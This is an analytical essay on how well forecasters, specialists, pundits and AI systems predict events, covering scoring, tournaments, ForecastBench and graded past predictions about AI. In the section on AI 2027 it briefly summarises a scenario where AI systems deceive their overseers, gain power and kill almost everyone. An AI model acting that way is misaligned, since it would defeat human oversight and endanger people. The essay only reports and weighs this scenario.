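A few questions can't show who is the better forecaster. Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 70%. The first is better, but her expected lead is only 0.01 per question. On any single question she is either 0.05 ahead or 0.15 behind, so luck easily outweighs her skill. After five questions, she has a 26% chance of having the worse score. That chance is still 9% after 100 questions and falls to 3% after about 250.

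This assumes that the questions are independent. Fifty forecasts about AI that all depend on whether progress speeds up may provide little more evidence than one or two, because they will tend to come true or fail together.

Luck is an even bigger problem when many people make forecasts and the public hears only from those who were right. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average about one will get all ten right.

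Early results can mislead researchers too. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators said AI had caught up. Good Judgment reports that by April, after more questions had resolved, only one of the four was still above the median.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. No attack came,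 so the estimate's Brier score would be 0.04 on the lowest reading and 0.64 on the highest.

People agree much more on the meaning of some probability phrases than of others. Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. Among the analysts, 83% put "likely" within ten points of 70%, but only about half put "serious possibility" within ten points of its most common answer. More recently, over 5,000 people took an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. Thimons (2026) calculated the range of the middle 80% of answers for each phrase in *Tidy Tuesday*.

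| Phrase | Source | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | Thimons | 60–85% |
| "Could happen" | Thimons | 15–60% |
| "Realistic possibility" | Thimons | 25–80% |
| "Serious possibility" | Wark | 25–95% |

Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that "realistic possibility" officially means a 40–50% chance in Britain, but the median answer in his quiz was 60%. Most respondents were well-educated native English speakers, so the general public may disagree even more.

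A forecast that uses "likely" can therefore be scored roughly, but not one that uses "could". Coxon reported a belief that AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. If that doesn't happen, the forecast would score 0.02 if "could" meant 15% and 0.36 if it meant 60%. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* argues that pundits use words like "may" and "could" because they can claim credit if the event happens and avoid blame if it doesn't.

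Kent tried to get his colleagues to use fixed meanings, such as 75% for "probable", give or take about 12 points. Some resisted because they thought this gave language a false precision. Kent accepted that the evidence is sometimes too thin to give any odds, and wanted to keep the plain word "possible" for those cases. It seems honest to describe many AI dangers that way, but a forecast that says only "possible" can't be scored.

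A forecast with no date has no set time at which it can be scored, and dates can be as vague as probabilities. In Wark's survey, 19% of respondents took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% took it to mean two to four, and 34% took it to mean two to five.

People can also avoid a bad score by moving the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster an 80% chance of happening within two years, then repeats the forecast after two years and again after four. If the disaster happens in the third period, she will probably say she was right all along. But her three forecasts score 0.64, 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.44, which is much worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% each time. The same applies to someone who announces every year that AI progress is about to stall. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is reasonable, as long as the old one stays on the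 record.

### Turning punditry into forecasts

Researchers can still score some vague statements if they decide beforehand how to interpret them. Donaldson and her colleagues, who were students at Hamilton College, scored predictions by newspaper columnists and guests on Sunday television shows around the 2008 US election. They drew up a dictionary that matched a pundit's words to a scale from 1 (cannot happen) to 5 (will happen), and rated the outcome on a similar scale. They also recorded each prediction's time frame in months and, if it was conditional, whether the condition had come true.

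*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* covers 472 predictions by 26 people. Only nine of them did better than a coin toss, according to Hamilton College's *Welcome to beat the press*. This is weaker evidence against the others than it sounds, because the average pundit had only about 18 predictions. Coin tosses would get 13 or more out of 18 right about 5% of the time, so 13 would be a reasonable threshold for ruling out luck. But someone who is right 65% of the time would reach it only about one time in three. A coin toss is also an odd baseline for elections, where it is often obvious who will win. The Hamilton students also replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions, so the vaguest pundits were not scored.

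In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues took 237 predictions from 14 documents on international politics, including two US intelligence estimates. They had several people read each document and write down the probability they thought it gave to each event, rather than using a dictionary to convert the wording into probabilities. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened.

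The readers' probabilities were fairly similar, although one reader's average was 71% and another's was 62%. When two judges both gave a definite answer about an event, they agreed 79% of the time. Both readers and judges disagreed about some predictions. For example, three readers gave 70%, 30% and 50% to the claim that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and the judges disagreed about whether it had. A usable outcome was available for 187 predictions, so the results describe the clearer predictions in the documents.

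The readers inferred an average probability of 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that didn't. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.356. Lehner and colleagues call this accuracy quite high, since someone who always said 50% would get 0.50. But they averaged the differences without squaring them, which rewards exaggeration. Someone who had declared all 187 events certain would have scored 0.385, almost as well as the documents. The more informative calibration results show that the inferred probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average. The documents were therefore better calibrated than the raw error suggests.

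The readers did most of their work years after the events, and they may have read a vague phrase as more confident if they knew the event had happened. For the last three documents, Lehner and colleagues avoided this by collecting the probabilities before the events were due.

Language models could now do this kind of reading cheaply for thousands of articles and videos, but they may not read probability words as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions, and the models rated them as more probable than people typically do. Ratings of "possible" varied most. A model grading warnings about AI could therefore make cautious speakers look more alarmed than they were, so researchers would need to check its readings against people's.

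## Do specialists forecast better than informed outsiders?

The best-known evidence against expert forecasters comes from Philip Tetlock, who found that 284 experts on politics and economics typically did worse than simple extrapolation. He began collecting their forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. On average, the experts were roughly as accurate as someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Tetlock compared the experts to a chimpanzee throwing darts, and many people have taken the study to show that expertise is worthless.

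In Philip Tetlock's study of expert political forecasts, undergraduates who had read only a short briefing on each subject did far worse than the experts, so knowledge helped. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did no better than chance, while those who drew on many ideas beat it by a modest margin. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, Tetlock added that the experts did best on questions about the coming year and were close to chance three to five years ahead. Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually concern events at least that far away.

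Specialising made much less difference. Experts who answered questions outside their own field did about as well as the people who worked in it. Someone who followed world affairs closely seems to have known most of what was useful for these questions. But the outsiders were professional analysts, and Tetlock hadn't picked them for their accuracy.

### Amateurs with a good record

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a four-year forecasting contest on world politics and economics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, and won easily, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023). *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) puts the number of volunteers at about 5,000. Each year the project called the most accurate 2% of them superforecasters and put them in teams together.

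Superforecasters became more accurate in the year after their initial success. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average, so at least part of their success was skill, although working with other good forecasters probably helped too. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives an error score of 0.146 for superforecasters' pooled forecasts, about 25% lower than the 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

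These results show that some amateurs forecast much better than others, but they don't show that amateurs forecast better than specialists. *Asking Better Questions* nevertheless concludes that expertise is not the main predictor of success. People who believe this often cite the claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts, who could read secret reports, by about 30%.

The study behind that claim compared an internal prediction market, where analysts traded on the outcomes of events, with the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts. This method used forecasts from thousands of regular volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, so the study did not test superforecasters on their own. The method gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence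 Community* puts the method's lead over the analysts' market at 34.7%.

Much of that lead came from how the forecasts were combined. The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they traded in their own prediction market, but a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

The analysts weren't necessarily forecasting in their own field, either. They could choose their questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been answering questions about the rouble. That would make specialists look worse than they are. But the analysts were also a small, self-selected part of the intelligence community, and *Too soon to tell* (2019) suggests that they may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues, which would make specialists look better than they are.

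*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports a search for every comparison of the two groups, which found few other useful studies. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, then unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters led by about 3%. The others had too few experts to combine their forecasts properly, or the experts had goals besides accuracy. The reviewers spent only about two working weeks on this, so they may have missed something.

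Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, replied that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters. This is a fair criticism, but it also means that the studies can't support the claim that superforecasters beat experts. Hatch thinks the best forecasts come from using both.

technicalities and colleagues also suspected, with only 40% confidence, that specialist knowledge might matter more in complicated fields such as machine learning. A tournament that began three months later made it possible to check.

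### Both groups on the same questions

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had pointed out that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because the outcomes arrive too slowly for forecasters to learn from them and short-term proxies are hard to find. The XPT therefore asked about several time spans. Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions about the next three years, about ten years ahead, and about thirty years or more.

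The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. There were almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, because 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began. Some accounts reverse these figures, but the groups were close enough in size that the discrepancy doesn't affect the results.

Participants first made forecasts on their own. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the two sides argued and forecast again. Participants could earn rewards for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Even so, Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

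The XPT's organisers advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worried about existential risk. The tournament's specialists may therefore have been more worried than their fields as a whole.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by the middle of 2025. These questions covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Overall, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, this is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

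Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. They had answered a survey, while the participants had months to research and argue, so effort may explain some of the gap. The result is still evidence against treating anyone's guess as equal to an expert's, although careful outsiders with good forecasting records did as well as specialists.

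Neither specialists nor superforecasters did well in absolute terms. Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to predict that the trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules suited many of the questions, because those questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

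The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. This gave the median a weak advantage over a forecast of "no change", but not over a forecast that the trend would continue. A reader choosing between one specialist and one superforecaster would have found the median of either group much more useful.

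### The AI questions

The groups did about equally well overall, but they differed greatly on AI. Four of the resolved questions were about AI performance on particular tests. Three asked how well AI systems would do on MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

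| Test | Probability superforecasters gave to what happened | Probability specialists gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more every time. The specialists' probability for a result, divided by the superforecasters', measures how strongly that result favours the specialists. This ratio is about 2.2 for QuALITY, 3.7 for the Olympiad, and in between for the other two. The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1, but that figure would be right only if the results were independent, and all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. The combined evidence is therefore probably about as strong as a single result, perhaps three or four to one.

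On climate technology, by contrast, superforecasters were closer than specialists. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual total was 0.01 million.

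In both fields, the specialists expected faster technological change. This made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about climate technology, which didn't. People who work on a technology may generally expect too much of it, and AI happened to be the exception. Or AI specialists may have noticed a real pattern in how their systems improved with scale. Six results are too few to distinguish between these explanations, although the second is more plausible in a field where the same people are repeatedly surprised in the same direction.

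Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) supports this for the specialists as a group and on a few tests, but it doesn't show that the most worried specialists were the most accurate.

These results should reduce confidence in cautious outsiders' forecasts of AI progress. They also weaken the case for a very low forecast of catastrophe if the forecaster expected AI to remain weak for decades, but not if she thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard or that governments would step in. The XPT's superforecasters more than quadrupled their 0.38% forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 when asked to assume very advanced AI by 2070, so timing clearly mattered to them. But four times 0.38%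 is only about 1.5%, half the specialists' figure.

The most accurate participants in the XPT disagreed about the larger risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk, none of them statistically significant. This is weak evidence that no connection exists, because most of the 38 questions had little to do with AI and all of them concerned the near future. But it means the XPT's scores can't yet be used to claim that better forecasters are either more or less worried about existential risk.

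The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most mental tasks) exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists at 9%. If he has, it would be another large mistake for the superforecasters, but if he hasn't, the result would barely favour them, because both groups thought that outcome likely.

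### The public, specialists and superforecasters since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, lets researchers compare the groups again after several years of rapid AI progress. It includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public alongside its experts. Most of the members of the public had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they may know more about AI than a typical poll respondent, even though the organisers reweighted their answers to match the US population.

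In LEAP's first three rounds, the public expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. For example, the median expert predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the public predicted 12%. Experts expected workers to use generative AI for 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the public expected 10%. Many people who tell pollsters they fear AI may therefore expect it to advance more slowly than specialists do.

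In LEAP, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, as in the XPT. The gap may be smaller in LEAP because superforecasters changed their minds after badly underestimating AI progress. But the two studies also recruited different specialists and asked different questions, which could explain the smaller gap on its own.

A specialist's field made little difference to their forecasts of AI progress. The organisers compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, two groups at a time. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to by chance. This counts against the common belief that economists are more sceptical about AI than people who work in the industry.

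The leaders of AI companies, however, are far from typical of specialists. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things, much sooner than LEAP's median expert expects. A news report that quotes a chief executive to show "what insiders think" may be presenting a forecast of unusually fast progress.

Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or 2040, so these differences don't yet show who is right. But one question is close to being settled. In a round published in February 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. By July 2026 the best AI systems roughly matched superforecasters, so the superforecasters' date looks the most accurate of the three, though it may be too late.

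Superforecasters expected faster AI progress on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, than AI experts did. Forecasting is the one field where superforecasters are the specialists, and they also knew the test well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* shows that several of them expected an early AI win partly because of how the test works, and didn't think it would prove much. They could be right about the date for that reason and still doubt that AI forecasts better than they do.

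### Have AI systems caught up with the best outsiders?

When Karger and colleagues first compared people and AI systems on ForecastBench in 2024, superforecasters were clearly the most accurate. The general public's median forecast was about as accurate as the best language models of the time. AI has improved since, and a system that matches superforecasters today is also more accurate than that public median.

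AI systems have an advantage on ForecastBench's "dataset" questions, such as those about share prices, because they can look up and process many figures quickly. The benchmark's "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. They often concern single events, such as elections, and depend more on judgement.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

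"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal". For Cassi's system, the test gave a p-value of 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were about 0.15. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a real difference that the test was too imprecise to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute says the evidence fits equal accuracy better than it fits an AI lead.

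The most serious objection is still that the human scores are old. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the difficulty of later questions becomes less reliable over time, and it has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment says the test leaves out much of what makes its forecasters good, such as working in teams and revising forecasts as news arrives. One participant in LEAP observed that with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Both points are reasonable. Good Judgment's objection about data-heavy questions has weakened since an AI system took the lead on market questions as well.

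But the market questions also don't measure judgement alone, because forecasters see a recent market price alongside each one. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed more than 400,000 forecasts to see which entries beat that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying it would have. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a few entries would look good by chance.

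Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market price. Each beat it when tested alone, and Dominus defends testing them alone because other people had singled them out before his analysis. The evidence for the superforecasters is 57 resolved market questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

The clearest evidence of how much the price helps comes from the test's own basic models, which answer the same questions with and without it. They scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Simply copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models are simpler than Cassi's system, and nobody has published the same comparison for the leading entries. Still, a high score on these questions depends heavily on the crowd that set the price, for people as well as models.

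In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, humans finished first and second and Preseen's AI system came third. Partway through the summer contest, Preseen's system was in 40th place, which shows how much luck affects a single season. Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that the best people and the best AI systems perform too similarly to tell which are better.

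Alexander also asked two AI forecasting systems about a more unusual possibility, a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One put the chance at 1% and the other at 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the systems aren't good at this kind of question, but admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his worldview.

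His reason is still a good one. People and machines are called superforecasters because of their record on short, well-defined questions about elections, prices and wars. An unprecedented treaty resembles those questions only slightly, and human extinction resembles them even less. Anyone who sets aside the 1% for this reason should also set aside the same systems' forecasts of AI catastrophe, whether low or high, even if they like the number.

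## How have earlier predictions about technology and doom turned out?

Most questions in forecasting tournaments cover the next few months or years. Predictions made decades ahead are more like today's forecasts of AI catastrophe, and some of them can now be graded. Reviewers have reported hit rates from 3% to 76%, depending on whose predictions they chose and how strictly they graded them.

### Human-level AI, always twenty years away

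Researchers, philosophers and journalists have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range.

Armstrong and Sotala used the dates people had predicted for human-level AI to test two old jokes about the field. One is that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. This was false, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The other, that AI is always about twenty years away, had some truth in it. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years ahead in 34% of the 62 expert predictions and 39% of the 33 non-expert ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable.

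That conclusion was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the public data had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who cited experts could count as an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree they made a mistake, and Armstrong provided a new breakdown.

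| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups' predictions no longer look alike. People trying to build general AI expected it soonest, and people outside the field expected it latest. This could be because the builders knew more, or because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to try to build it.

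The review can't show which group was more accurate, because few of the predicted dates had passed. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 were made about as far ahead of their target dates as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala call this similarity uncanny and take it as a sign that newer predictions may share the same errors. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its deadline was fairly short.

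Published predictions may also be bolder than what most researchers think. In 1973 Donald Michie polled 63 people working in or around AI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that only 17 expected adult-level AI within 20 years, while 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose longer. The 17 were wrong, the 20 were right or wrong depending on how one defines adult-level AI, and the 26 may still be right. This is only one poll, but it suggests that bold quotations are a poor record of what a field believed.

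Expert overconfidence is a problem regardless of how experts compare with anyone else. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) found it in their case studies and concluded that models did better than expert judgement.

### Why graders disagree about futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply is that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. To test this, he looked for old predictions by people who weren't famous for having been right, and chose those of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

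He asked Arb Research to grade them. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). The graders also rated difficulty from 1 (people already knew it) to 5 (there was no trend to extrapolate). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the author's average time horizon.

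In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. His hit rates leave out the ambiguous cases. The third column of the table gives the hit rates with those cases counted as misses.

| Writer | Hit rate | Hit rate if ambiguous cases count as misses | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 48% |
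| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov's successes are the most impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions that clearly proved right or wrong, only one was right. Some of his successes were easy, such as predicting that there would be no time travel. He also correctly predicted that humanity would not go extinct.

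Stricter grading of other futurists has found much lower accuracy, at about 10% for the trend forecaster Patrick Dixon, 7% for Kurzweil and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. A business partner of Kurzweil's had claimed 86% accuracy for the same list of Kurzweil's predictions.

Part of the difference arises because Kurzweil and Kaku tended to expect enormous changes within a decade or two. Grading also contributes. A strict grader counts a near miss as a miss, but the table shows that this would lower the novelists' scores by only 4 to 9 points. The treatment of vague predictions probably matters more. Arb gave Asimov credit for writing that the consequences of waste and pollution would become more apparent, a prediction that a strict grader would have rejected. It also marked Heinlein right for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and changed this to ambiguous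 only after a reader objected.

The graders also asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range predictions are good enough to take seriously, and a 45% hit rate on surprising claims is fine for that purpose. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular futurist needs a much higher rate. Karnofsky admits there is no clear benchmark, and he had a thesis about AI to defend.

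Neither kind of grading measures calibration, because these writers rarely gave probabilities. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener are a partial exception. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy interprets the wording of the forecasts in their book *The Year 2000* as 90–95% confidence, but only about 45% of them came true. If they meant 90%, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Karnofsky sensibly concludes that people can have interesting and fairly accurate ideas about the future and still be much too sure of them.

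### Grading *AI 2027*

Most warnings about AI make few claims that can be checked within a year. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is an exception because it includes many figures. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. His co-authors include the superforecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

Kokotajlo already had one apparent success, a 2021 essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". Alexander says in *Introducing AI 2027* that it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the next four years. This evidence is limited, since Alexander is Kokotajlo's colleague and people remember the essay because it did well. It is still better evidence than most forecasters can offer, because Kokotajlo wrote the essay before ChatGPT existed.

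The clearest forecast to check in *AI 2027* was that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix problems in real software. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) notes that one of Anthropic's models had reached 80% in August and another 82% by 29 September, and calls this "remarkably close". That is fair, although the scores were slightly lower and later than forecast. Someone who expected AI to keep improving at coding without ever threatening anyone could have made the same forecast.

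In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded all the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate the project later raised to about 75%. A development that the scenario places two years after publication would take just over three years at 65% of the predicted pace, or two years and eight months at 75%.

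An average like this can hide large differences. AI companies' revenue grew faster than predicted, while "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI researchers' work, was lower than predicted. Uplift is especially important because the scenario depends on AI systems helping to build better ones. If uplift stays small, progress may never accelerate as the scenario describes, however accurate the revenue forecast is.

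Uplift, the amount by which AI tools speed up work, is also very hard to measure. A reader of the grading post complained that most of the data consists of people's own impressions, and that users of one Anthropic model had reported speed-ups from 30% to 700%. The AI Futures Project replied that it also wanted better estimates, and conceded that its figure for early 2025 had been too high. It had published the scenario before a study by the research organisation METR found that AI tools were slowing programmers down. By late 2025, uplift had reached about the level the project had assumed for the start of the year.

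Some of the disagreement with *AI 2027* came from people who had worked on it. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast behind the scenario, expected AI to take about three times as long to outperform the best human programmers as the other forecasters expected. The published scenario follows the faster view, so someone who reads only the scenario could easily miss how far apart the forecasters were.

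According to a clarification quoted in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, the scenario's authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032 because they thought long delays were quite possible. Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore consistent with their forecasts. It would be a mistake to call the scenario a failure because AGI arrives in 2029, or to count any arrival within the next ten years as a success.

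This grading does not show whether the catastrophic ending is likely. In one version, AI systems deceive the people in charge and eventually kill almost everyone. For that to happen, the systems must acquire goals of their own, hide them, gain enough power and overcome whatever people do in response. Benchmark scores and revenue in 2025 do not test any of these steps. Two people could agree on every figure for 2025 and put the chance of extinction at 70% and 0.1%, and the results would not show whose estimate was better.

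The results are relevant to the timing, but a roughly accurate opening does not confirm the whole story.

A second forecast from the same period is *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions: three are on track, one is clearly wrong, two are open and two are too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. Those on track could still turn out wrong, so only one of the eight has a definite result after two years. The scorecard specifies in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the grading later.

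### Sceptics who were wrong

Confident sceptics have also been badly wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. That summer the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, but it took 19 years.

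These two examples are hand-picked, so they don't show that sceptics are usually wrong. For the same reason, a list of failed prophecies doesn't show that people who raise alarms are usually wrong. The XPT's wrong forecasts about AI progress are better evidence, because its participants all answered the same questions in advance.

Hofstadter and Hut were both wrong about what a machine would need to perform a task. Hofstadter thought chess required general intelligence, but it turned out to require fast search. People who say that AI could never take over without consciousness, a body or human-like motives may be making the same kind of assumption. But the chess example can also be reassuring, because a machine became superhuman at one difficult task without becoming dangerous or even especially versatile.

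### "People have always predicted doom"

The most popular argument against AI catastrophe is that people have always predicted the end of the world and always been wrong. Ben Landau-Taylor makes a careful version of this argument in Palladium. He finds no popular belief that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War. Since then, people have feared one such threat after another: air war, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

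Landau-Taylor also describes how these fears develop. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then argue more loosely that it could happen within a decade or two, and the public hears that argument without its caveats. When the disaster hasn't arrived after about twenty or thirty years, people lose interest. Landau-Taylor thinks each warning should be assessed on its technical merits, and he doesn't claim that this pattern refutes any particular one. He thinks the weak point is usually the step from saying a disaster is possible in principle to saying it will happen soon.

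The short version people repeat in arguments about AI is much stronger and depends on several steps that are easy to get wrong.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The prediction specified an event and a date, and it was wrong. Famines did occur, but on a much smaller scale, and food is far more plentiful today.

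Other entries are less clear. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly from the air. He was wrong about civilisation, but the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, by Landau-Taylor's estimate. Someone who ignored Baldwin because earlier prophets had been wrong would have made a worse mistake than he did. Scientists predict several degrees of global warming and serious disruption, and this is still under way, so their prediction doesn't belong on a list of failures. Only the popular version, in which the Earth soon becomes uninhabitable, is a doom prediction of the relevant kind.

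A list of famous false alarms also leaves out false reassurances, which people rarely collect. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would have to gather every prediction about a set of dangers before knowing which predictions came true, as Arb tried to do with its three writers.

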